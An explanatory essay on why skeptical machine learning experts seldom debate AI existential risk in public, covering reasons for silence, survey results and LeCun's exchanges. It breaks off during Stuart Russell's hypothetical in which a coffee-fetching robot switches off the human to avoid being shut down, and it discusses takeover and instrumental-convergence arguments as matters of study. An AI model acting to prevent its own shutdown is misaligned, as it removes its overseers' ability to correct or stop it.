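# Why skeptical machine learning experts rarely join the public debate on AI risk

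## The debate over AI risk and what joining it costs an expert

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Experts' estimates of its probability, informally called p(doom), differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a range from 99%, the estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, the estimate of Yann LeCun. LeCun is one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind nearly all current AI systems.

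Experts who worry about AI risk often say so in public. In May 2023 many of the field's most prominent scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). There are also many skeptical experts, meaning people with professional standing in AI who think existential risk is very unlikely or too speculative to guide action, but few of them publicly debate those who believe in the risk. This matters to people outside the field who judge expert opinion by what experts say in public.

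### The argument and the people who make it

The basic argument for worry is by analogy with human intelligence, which let one species outcompete others for resources. Many of those others went extinct, and AI systems could do the same to humans. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, gave a more concrete version, in which AI displaces people economically and then, by manipulating them, politically. Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, argued that holding the tools may not keep humans in charge, because many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. The dispute is hard to settle in large part because no safe experiment can show whether a given system would escape and kill everyone.

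In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of skeptics' arguments and rejected nearly all of them. Common ones include that superintelligence is centuries away, that AI can remain a tool without aims of its own, that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that a drive for control will not appear unless someone programs it in.

The two sides once disagreed less than their tone suggested. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarized the blogger Scott Alexander's review of prominent researchers' statements. Alexander found that skeptics and "believers" both thought a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic or ban research. They differed in emphasis, with skeptics stressing the second point and believers the first. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks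 from technology, published the summary, and a skeptic might have described less agreement.

The AI risk community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and campaigners who treat existential risk from AI as urgent. It developed largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) some 25 years ago, and many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his writings with drawing them in, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Much of the community's discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong. Much of its money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and now counts AI among its main concerns. The most prominent of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million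 into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer.

The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the AI safety community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A machine learning professor would ordinarily follow only the research papers. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the whole subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

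Safety researchers outside academia also kept their distance. When Krueger asked them why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have won the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working professionally on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) is not enough. For most of the debate's history, skeptical professors had few occasions to meet forum writers who were frightened of AI. That had begun to change by late 2025, when Saphra was calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

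### Five reasons for saying nothing

Experts may stay out of the debate because they have never encountered the arguments, find them unimportant, lack the time, are bound by their employers' rules, or fear for their reputations. These five reasons look the same from outside. Only the last is deterrence, because those experts have a view and are free to voice it but hold back to protect their reputations.

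Many AI experts are unfamiliar with the arguments about AI risk. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is a central claim of those worried about AI risk, that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For the alignment problem itself, the figure was 33%. The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Krueger, after ten years in the field, also thought his colleagues were often ignorant of the case for concern, and Yampolskiy wrote that an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. All three writers take the risk seriously, and blaming ignorance for others' skepticism favors their side. The correlation could equally mean that skepticism leads to unfamiliarity,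 since people rarely read up on a subject they already consider silly.

Many experts know the arguments and are not persuaded. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a large poll by the research group AI Impacts and later regretted it. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven told Scientific American that the poll emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk drew attention away from urgent existing problems. The motivation gap, meaning the difference in effort between people who think an issue is a matter of survival and people who don't, may be enough to keep such experts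 silent, even if nobody frightens them.

Lack of time is the most mundane of the five reasons and probably an underrated one. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the same poll. She told Scientific American that she generally does not answer e-mails from strangers "asking me to do more work". Biologists and physicists interviewed for *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* (2012) also complained that the pressure to publish left little time for the public, and that universities hardly rewarded outreach, least of all in tenure decisions. Commissioned engagement removes this obstacle more directly than the other four, because somebody asks the expert to take part, usually for pay, in a task with a defined question and end point.

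Employers restrict what the people closest to the technology can say publicly. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher told the outlet that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that account is right, the review process stops worried employees far more often than skeptical ones.

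In November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asked for the removal of contract clauses that they said could silence warnings about AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not hold former employees to the restriction and that new recruits now sign different terms. The older contracts remain in dispute. A contract clause resembles deterrence because it also works by threat, but the threat comes from one identifiable party who can withdraw it, whereas nobody can withdraw the opinion of a whole profession.

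### What each side stands to lose

Reputational damage here means losing standing with colleagues, employers, funders or the public by taking part in the debate. It affects experts on both sides, in different forms.

A skeptic who replies at length to a fringe idea makes it seem more credible, because onlookers infer that a serious person thought it worth the time. Van Erven's regret over a questionnaire suggests that even minor participation can make a skeptic feel complicit.

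A skeptic's words may also be used to support the other side. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to answer the AI Impacts questions after reading them. Some asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. He told Scientific American that almost any result on those questions could support alarming conclusions. His concern about how the answers would be used was reasonable, since newspapers reduced the poll to a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Dietterich was more concerned about misuse of his opinion than damage to his reputation, and he explained his refusal on the record, so his is at most a mild case of deterrence. Some scientists who commented on environmental policy in Sweden had worse experiences. In *Coping with an antagonistic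 climate* (2025), they describe a media outlet that reused an interviewee's quotations in different contexts, and politicians who used another's simplified message against an environmental organization. Several became wary of the media as a result.

Experts who join the debate also risk losing an argument in unfamiliar terms. The AI risk community has spent two decades developing its case and a vocabulary that includes "instrumental convergence" and "crux", a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. A professor with a hundred papers on computer vision can look like a beginner in that company. (The most concerned people in Field's survey, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.) Yampolskiy classes such professors as "Wrong Experts", on the ground that skill in building AI is not skill in judging its safety. He also writes of "AI risk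 denial", which he compares to climate change denial, and borrows a list of measures against misinformation about superintelligence that he says would also work against skepticism of AI risk. One of these measures is to create "reputation costs", so skeptics have reason to fear for their reputations.

Worried experts risk looking like cranks. Yampolskiy lists names that critics have used for people on his side, including "fearmongers", "alchemists" and "luddite". He also suspects many researchers of "Terminator-aversion", a habit of associating every mention of AI risk with Hollywood films. Krueger wrote in 2023 that when outsiders raised the alarm, AI researchers hastily dismissed them as uninformed and their fears as science fiction. Around that time, the White House press secretary laughed at a reporter's question about extinction. An expert who repeated the outsiders' worries could expect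 a similar response.

The other charge against worried experts is that they endanger their colleagues' livelihoods. Yampolskiy uses the name "Keep it Quiet" for the objection that researchers should avoid talking publicly about AI risk because it may lose the field its research funding and bring on government regulation. The objection reflects the memory of "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after AI failed to meet expectations. Krueger traces the field's reticence to the same history. By 2012, he writes, several failed cycles of hype had led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded, and to narrow their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving.

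How many people hold the "keep it quiet" view is unknown. Yampolskiy lists objections without estimating how many people share them, and his direct evidence is one episode, in which a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led unnamed senior researchers to get in touch and express concern about its effect on the field's funding. He also lists fear of retaliation by important AI researchers, but in a single line without an example. Skeptics who fear for the field's funding have a motive to rebut the alarm in public, but also a reason to stay quiet, because a rebuttal keeps the alarm in the news. In 2009 an AAAI panel favored speaking publicly. It was skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and suggested outreach to explain why scientists thought such radical outcomes unlikely.

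### The price of visibility in other sciences

Nobody in these sources has measured what an AI researcher loses by speaking about existential risk. A partial substitute is research from other sciences on the "Sagan effect", the belief that popular, visible scientists are worse at science than colleagues who keep to the laboratory. It is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was denied tenure at Harvard in the 1960s and membership of the National Academy of Sciences in the 1990s, largely because of his fame, although he averaged more than one scientific publication a month throughout his career. The National Academies later published a defense of scientists like him, *The Case for the Science Popularizer* (2024).

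Stories of scientists being punished for speaking publicly are easy to find. Susana Martinez-Conde, Stephen Macknik and Devin Powell contacted 190 prominent science communicators for *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (Scientific American, 2016) and heard from 81. Many said that outreach had helped their careers, and others reported mixed results. One, under a pseudonym, said his grant applications began to fail after a successful TED talk, with anonymous reviewers complaining of "overexposed" work; he turned down a second talk and closed his laboratory to the press. Even people who had benefited from fame advised young scientists to be cautious. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman said that an assistant professor who writes for a general audience will probably not get tenure. The sample included only people who were still prominent communicators, so it would tend to miss anyone who had stopped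 early because of career damage.

The large-scale evidence suggests that public engagement does not harm scientists' careers. In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) matched the publication records of 3,659 scientists at the CNRS, the French national research center, with their reports of public talks, interviews and similar work. Those who did such work published 2.38 papers a year, against an average of 2.28, and in the life and physical sciences they also had stronger citation records relative to the length of their careers. Popularizing had a weak effect on promotion, mostly positive and rarely statistically significant.

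So the belief that popularizers are second-rate scientists is false, at least in France, but visibility may still be risky for some scientists. In the same data, 44% of scientists in the lowest grade did some popular work, against 57.5% in the highest. Once Jensen and colleagues compared people of the same grade and age, those with better citation records no longer did more popularizing. Much of the pattern may exist because scientists with secure standing face less risk from being visible.

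Political speech is also a closer model for a dispute about extinction than a school lecture on astronomy is, and the penalty for it is clearer. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, showed invented academic profiles to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. Political posts in a profile reduced the credibility of both the scientist and the research, and stronger posts reduced it more. Scientists they surveyed knew of the penalty and agreed on limiting political comment outside their expertise. A machine learning researcher who thinks of existential risk as philosophy or politics would conclude that they should limit their public comments on it.

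Those experiments measure the opinions of the public and the press, but experts may be most afraid of what their colleagues think. The evidence on colleagues' opinions is limited. Armstrong and Adamson (2021), in *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements*, noted that earlier work on advocacy and credibility had looked at society at large and not at fellow scientists. They asked British environmental scientists to rate an invented colleague who mixed science with advocacy in an interview, and the typical credibility rating was 8 out of 10. Only 91 of the 1,465 people they approached responded, and none saw a version without the advocacy, so we can't tell whether the rating would have been higher without it. The fear of a penalty is much better documented than the penalty itself, but that fear is enough to explain why experts stay silent.

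### An invented example of the selection effect

Anything that keeps experts quiet distorts what the public hears if it affects one side more than the other. This is a selection effect, which occurs when the people who speak differ systematically from those who do not.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 experts, 700 are skeptical of AI risk and 300 are worried about it. If 1% of the skeptics and 10% of the worried experts speak in public, the public hears from 7 skeptics and 30 worried experts. Worried experts are then 81% of those the public hears, though they make up 30% of the field.

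Anyone who knows the speaking rates can undo the distortion by dividing the voices on each side by that side's rate:

skeptics = 7 ÷ 0.01 = 700

worried experts = 30 ÷ 0.10 = 300

The skeptical share is 700 ÷ (700 + 300), or 70%, as it should be. Calculating the share requires only the ratio of the two rates. If worried experts are ten times as likely to speak, each skeptic who speaks represents ten times as many experts as each worried expert who does.

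Nobody knows the actual rates, and the answer depends heavily on the rates we assume. The table keeps the same 37 voices and the 10% rate for worried experts, and changes only the assumed rate for skeptics.

| Assumed speaking rate of skeptics | Skeptics implied by 7 voices | Skeptical share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,400 | 82% |
| 1% | 700 | 70% |
| 2% | 350 | 54% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% |
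| 10% | 70 | 19% |

Changing the assumed rate from 1% to 2% turns an estimated large skeptical majority into a near tie, and no observer could detect that difference in rates by watching the debate. Knowing the size of the field partly helps. At 2% the implied total is 650 experts, so an observer who knows that there are 1,000 can tell that one of the rates is wrong or that 350 people hold neither view. The estimate also varies by chance because the counts are small. Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, about a third of the time there will be either 4 or fewer skeptical voices, which lowers the estimated share to 57% or less, or 10 or more, which raises it to 77% or more.

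The imbalance could also run the other way. If 1% of worried experts and 10% of skeptics spoke publicly, as might happen in a profession where worry marks a person as a crank, the public would hear from 3 worried experts and 70 skeptics. Worried experts would then make up 4% of the voices in the debate, despite being 30% of the field.

Anonymously surveying the whole field or a random sample of it, instead of counting volunteers, removes experts' fear of being seen but not their other reasons for silence. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its poll, and 2,778 responded. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suspects that those who answer are disproportionately junior, or "keen to have their voices heard".

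## What AI researchers say in anonymous interviews and surveys

Anonymous interviews and surveys are the easiest way for an expert to state an opinion on AI risk. Colleagues do not learn who said what, no opponent writes a rebuttal, and taking part requires about an hour at most. If fear for their reputations keeps skeptical experts out of the public debate, their opinions should still appear in these studies.

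In the main surveys, most respondents gave catastrophe a small chance or agreed that their field should be concerned about it, but very few named it as their biggest worry. Most invited researchers never responded.

### Two sets of interviews

Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in March 2022 and asked them to explain their views on AI risk, and the skeptics among them gave reasons for theirs. Field later used 42 of these interviews, in which Gates had presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for a response. Field used a language model to help extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned the nine most common into survey statements. Several matched objections in Yampolskiy's collection, such as the claim that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly.

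Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred introductory material aimed at people like them, which tends to be written by other machine learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. Field's survey weakly supports this. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, and respondents rated an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, as the most convincing. The alternatives included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. No reading clearly changed people's minds. Still, researchers who dislike the style of the AI risk community's forum essays may never reach the argument.

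The second set of interviews had a narrower subject, the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former scientists at leading AI companies, and nine were academics, only three of them professors. The interviewers kept participants anonymous and let them skip questions and review their quotations before publication.

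Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers about explosive growth, but all except two participants were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion". One company scientist, who had been promised anonymity, said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". Very few other remarks in these studies mention a social penalty for talking this way.

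The 25 participants are not a representative sample of the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven participants had published on AI that improves AI or on related arguments, including critiques of them. Eight came through conference workshops on similar topics, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training program. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but a researcher who finds the subject silly is unlikely to have written about it and has little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

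### What the surveys found

The AI Impacts poll that van Erven came to regret is probably the best-known survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the answers in October 2023 and published the full results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had looked for everyone who published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working e-mail addresses, 15% responded.

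All respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They were then asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

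Each respondent also received one of three questions directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of these respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Thirty-five percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would.

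In a less-discussed part of the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". The survey's typical respondent also gave extinction-level outcomes a probability of about 5%. A researcher can consistently hold both opinions by thinking that the risk is real but that the public misunderstands it. Such a researcher would have trouble siding with either camp in a public argument.

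*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), reported a very different main finding. The team surveyed people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. They invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses they analyzed represent about 4% of those invited.

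The UCL team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Hype, at 5.1%, also ranked above existential risk. In response to a separate question, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

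Field's survey was much smaller but asked more about the reasons behind people's views. Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together, though many people had mixed views. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that AI would have no goals of its own and that an off switch would work, and they wanted human-level AI sooner. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, likely to develop drives for control and self-preservation, and that researchers should take catastrophe seriously.

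The survey's most quotable result shows that mixture. Some 77% of respondents (78% in the paper's abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. "Catastrophic" also covers more than extinction. One respondent wrote that the top misconception was that the danger would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society such as fake news and growing inequality.

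Another survey, by the AAAI, the professional society that Dietterich once led, had 475 respondents. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Neither result measures how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was.

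### Why the results seem to conflict

Journalists could use these surveys to report either that half of AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction or that only 3% worry about it. The table shows the three results that appear furthest apart.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 15% | Median chance of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
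| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online | 7.6% started it | 3.4% of written answers named existential risk as the main worry |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 experts, mostly academics | About 10% | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

Most of the conflict between the surveys comes from differences in their questions. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, agree that colleagues should be concerned about it, and still write "misinformation" when asked for their biggest worry. They would count as worried about extinction in two of the surveys and unworried in the third.

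Grace and colleagues' data support this explanation. They also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. When researchers weighed extinction-type scenarios against other problems, their ranking was much like the one the UCL team found by giving respondents a blank space for their answers.

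The 3.4% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They did this by hand, using 51 categories and assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk was separate from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all five gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may appear in more than one category. That is still a small minority, but as a single category it might have ranked first. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

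Numerical questions have the opposite weakness. Respondents must give a probability for something they may never have thought about, and the wording can change their answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. If wording can move a forecast by about 70 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction should not carry much weight.

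Answers also varied in other surveys that asked directly about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at two leading conferences, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers, 36% of whom agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, while 64% disagreed. Outside the profession, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median chance of 0.38%.

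Sampling explains less of the difference between the surveys than one might expect. The UCL team reached a broader population, including social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only use it, and such people may think less about advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of respondents who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But when Grace and colleagues widened their survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, the added respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the rest. Field's sample was more obviously skewed, since about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Leaving them out would reduce the 77% only a little, because academics and industry researchers also leaned strongly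 toward agreement.

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. The mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%.

The surveys above may not reflect what researchers think now. Field warned that rapid progress may make survey results invalid within a few years. All of these surveys came before *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That is well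 above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the two figures are comparable only if similar people answered similar questions.

### The argument over answering at all

Some skeptics think even an anonymous answer can help the other side. Dietterich told Scientific American that he liked some of the AI Impacts questions, but he thought the survey focused on how much people should worry, when policy needs a careful analysis of each risk. He doubted that most respondents had done such an analysis, and the survey did not ask them to back up their predictions. Van Erven complained that the questions never made clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Mitchell objected that the choice of conferences left out the main ones on AI ethics.

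O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran a rival survey, made a similar complaint. They argued that the AI Impacts team treated researchers as having special insight into the future, and that asking them for probabilities hid their uncertainty and the other ways they might describe the risks. They also pointed out that the organization behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replied in Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. She did not deny the link with effective altruism, and said criticism over it was "probably hard to head off". Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing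 Fund, which both fund work on existential risk, paid for the survey.

The survey's methods are a stronger defense than Grace's personal views. Her team kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid attracting worried people or putting off skeptical ones. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey. If junior people were more likely to answer, as Mitchell suspected, this probably changed the results little, because seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

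It is possible to estimate how much refusals like Dietterich's could have distorted the result. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Suppose that all 492 left because they disliked the questions, and that every one of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance. Of the 2,704 people who did answer that question, 38% gave it at least 10%, or about 1,028 people. Adding the 492 changes the share to:

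1,028 ÷ (2,704 + 492) = 32%

Even on these extreme assumptions, about a third of researchers would have given at least 10%. The calculation leaves out the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey, including skeptics who recognized the organizers. Most of the others cannot have objected to the questions, because they never saw them.

Dietterich's objection to questions that assume extremely capable machines has some merit, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible cannot say so in the answer. However, the direct questions about extinction asked only how likely future AI was to cause it, so someone who thought AGI impossible could have answered zero. Estimates on these questions were about as high as on those that assumed capable machines, or higher. Some respondents may have carried the assumption over from one question to the next, but the assumption alone doesn't explain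 the results.

None of this resolves van Erven's main concern, which was how others use the result, because respondents don't control the headline. The same problem affects worried researchers who answered the UCL survey. The title of Karanam's article is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and the subtitle is "Our survey suggests not". Anyone who feared extinction but wrote "misuse" as their greatest worry was counted as evidence for that answer.

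### Explanations from people in the field

Krueger's April 2023 online essay, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, describes an experience from his own career that suggests how silence can sustain itself. Before 2012, he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he did not pursue it because he assumed that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". He later decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

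If many newcomers reason as Krueger did, the silence can continue even if nobody is afraid to speak. Each newcomer sees calm colleagues, assumes that somebody has already dealt with the argument, and says nothing, which makes the next newcomer more confident in the same assumption. Krueger's essay is only one researcher's recollection, and he wrote it to encourage others to worry, but it is consistent with the finding that many experts don't know the basic terms of the debate.

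In 2022, members of the AI risk community argued that researchers who become worried rarely tell their colleagues, because the subject sounds strange and colleagues may hear it as an attack on their work. They added that scientists have few customs for acting on the distant consequences of their research. Opinion could then change in private without anyone noticing. In their view, researchers also have an incentive to make AI sound both powerful enough to matter and ordinary enough for a serious scientist to work on. Others in the community were less convinced. They thought that the arguments for AI risk were scattered and often dated, or that engineers had heard them and found them weak.

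Both explanations account better for silence among worried experts than among skeptical ones. A skeptic who tells colleagues that extinction is far-fetched doesn't sound strange or threaten anyone's work. If the social pressure is as these writers describe it, anonymous surveys should uncover hidden worry more often than hidden skepticism. In the AI Impacts results, many respondents gave catastrophe a substantial chance, which is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what the same people tell their colleagues.

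The UCL team suggested instead that researchers have varied opinions that the public does not hear. When it first released results in April 2025, the team wrote that those opinions were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). An expert whose interviews and articles hardly anyone noticed may seem to outsiders to have said nothing.

### Which reasons for silence the data support

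There is good evidence that many experts are unfamiliar with the arguments, but weaker evidence that this is why they are unconcerned. Field found that only 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. But across the whole sample, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were only slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). The reading experiment also gives little support to the idea that information would change minds, although one short passage is a weak test and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

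Lack of interest is the explanation with the broadest support. Few researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and many thought it overstated or remote. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues summarized Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. People with that view have no strong reason to campaign on either side.

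There is less evidence that lack of time keeps experts quiet, but it comes from an experiment. Before the main AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment makes busy people more willing to respond but doesn't make their opinions more respectable, so the result suggests that some silence is simply unwillingness to do unpaid work. Even with the offer, 85% of the people with working addresses did not respond.

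The surveys contain almost nothing about employers' restrictions. Field and colleagues persuaded seven current employees of leading AI companies to talk, but nobody knows how many others refused because of their contracts. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose respondents mostly worked in universities, warned that it will become harder to hear from researchers as more of their work moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

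None of these teams reports asking researchers whether they had kept quiet about AI risk for fear of what colleagues might think. The indirect evidence is a passing remark that people mock the word "singularity" and the recollections of people who are themselves worried about AI risk.

The response rates suggest that fear is not the main obstacle for most researchers. Anonymity removes nearly all of the risk to their reputations, and most of those invited still did not answer. They do not seem to have avoided this subject in particular, since Grace and colleagues got a 15% response rate and cite an analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing as large as theirs. Fear could still matter a great deal for the few experts who have strong opinions and would otherwise express them in public. A survey could test for this by telling a random half of respondents that their names would appear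 beside their answers, and then comparing the two halves' answers and dropout rates.

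## Yann LeCun and the public quarrels over AI risk

Yann LeCun has argued for years against the idea that AI poses an existential risk, on social media, on stage and in the press. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists call the three the "godfathers" of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that by June 2023 the other two had voiced regrets about their life's work, but LeCun disagreed with them. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Few skeptics had as much standing, so his quarrels show the drawbacks of arguing publicly even for an expert in a favorable position.

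### The coffee robot on Facebook

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote a short opinion piece called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A LessWrong user copied the exchange to the forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

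One commenter complained that LeCun had never directly addressed the argument from instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell then described a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, without any hatred or survival instinct.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it does so.

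leave the human alone: expected reward = 1 − p

press the button: expected reward = 1

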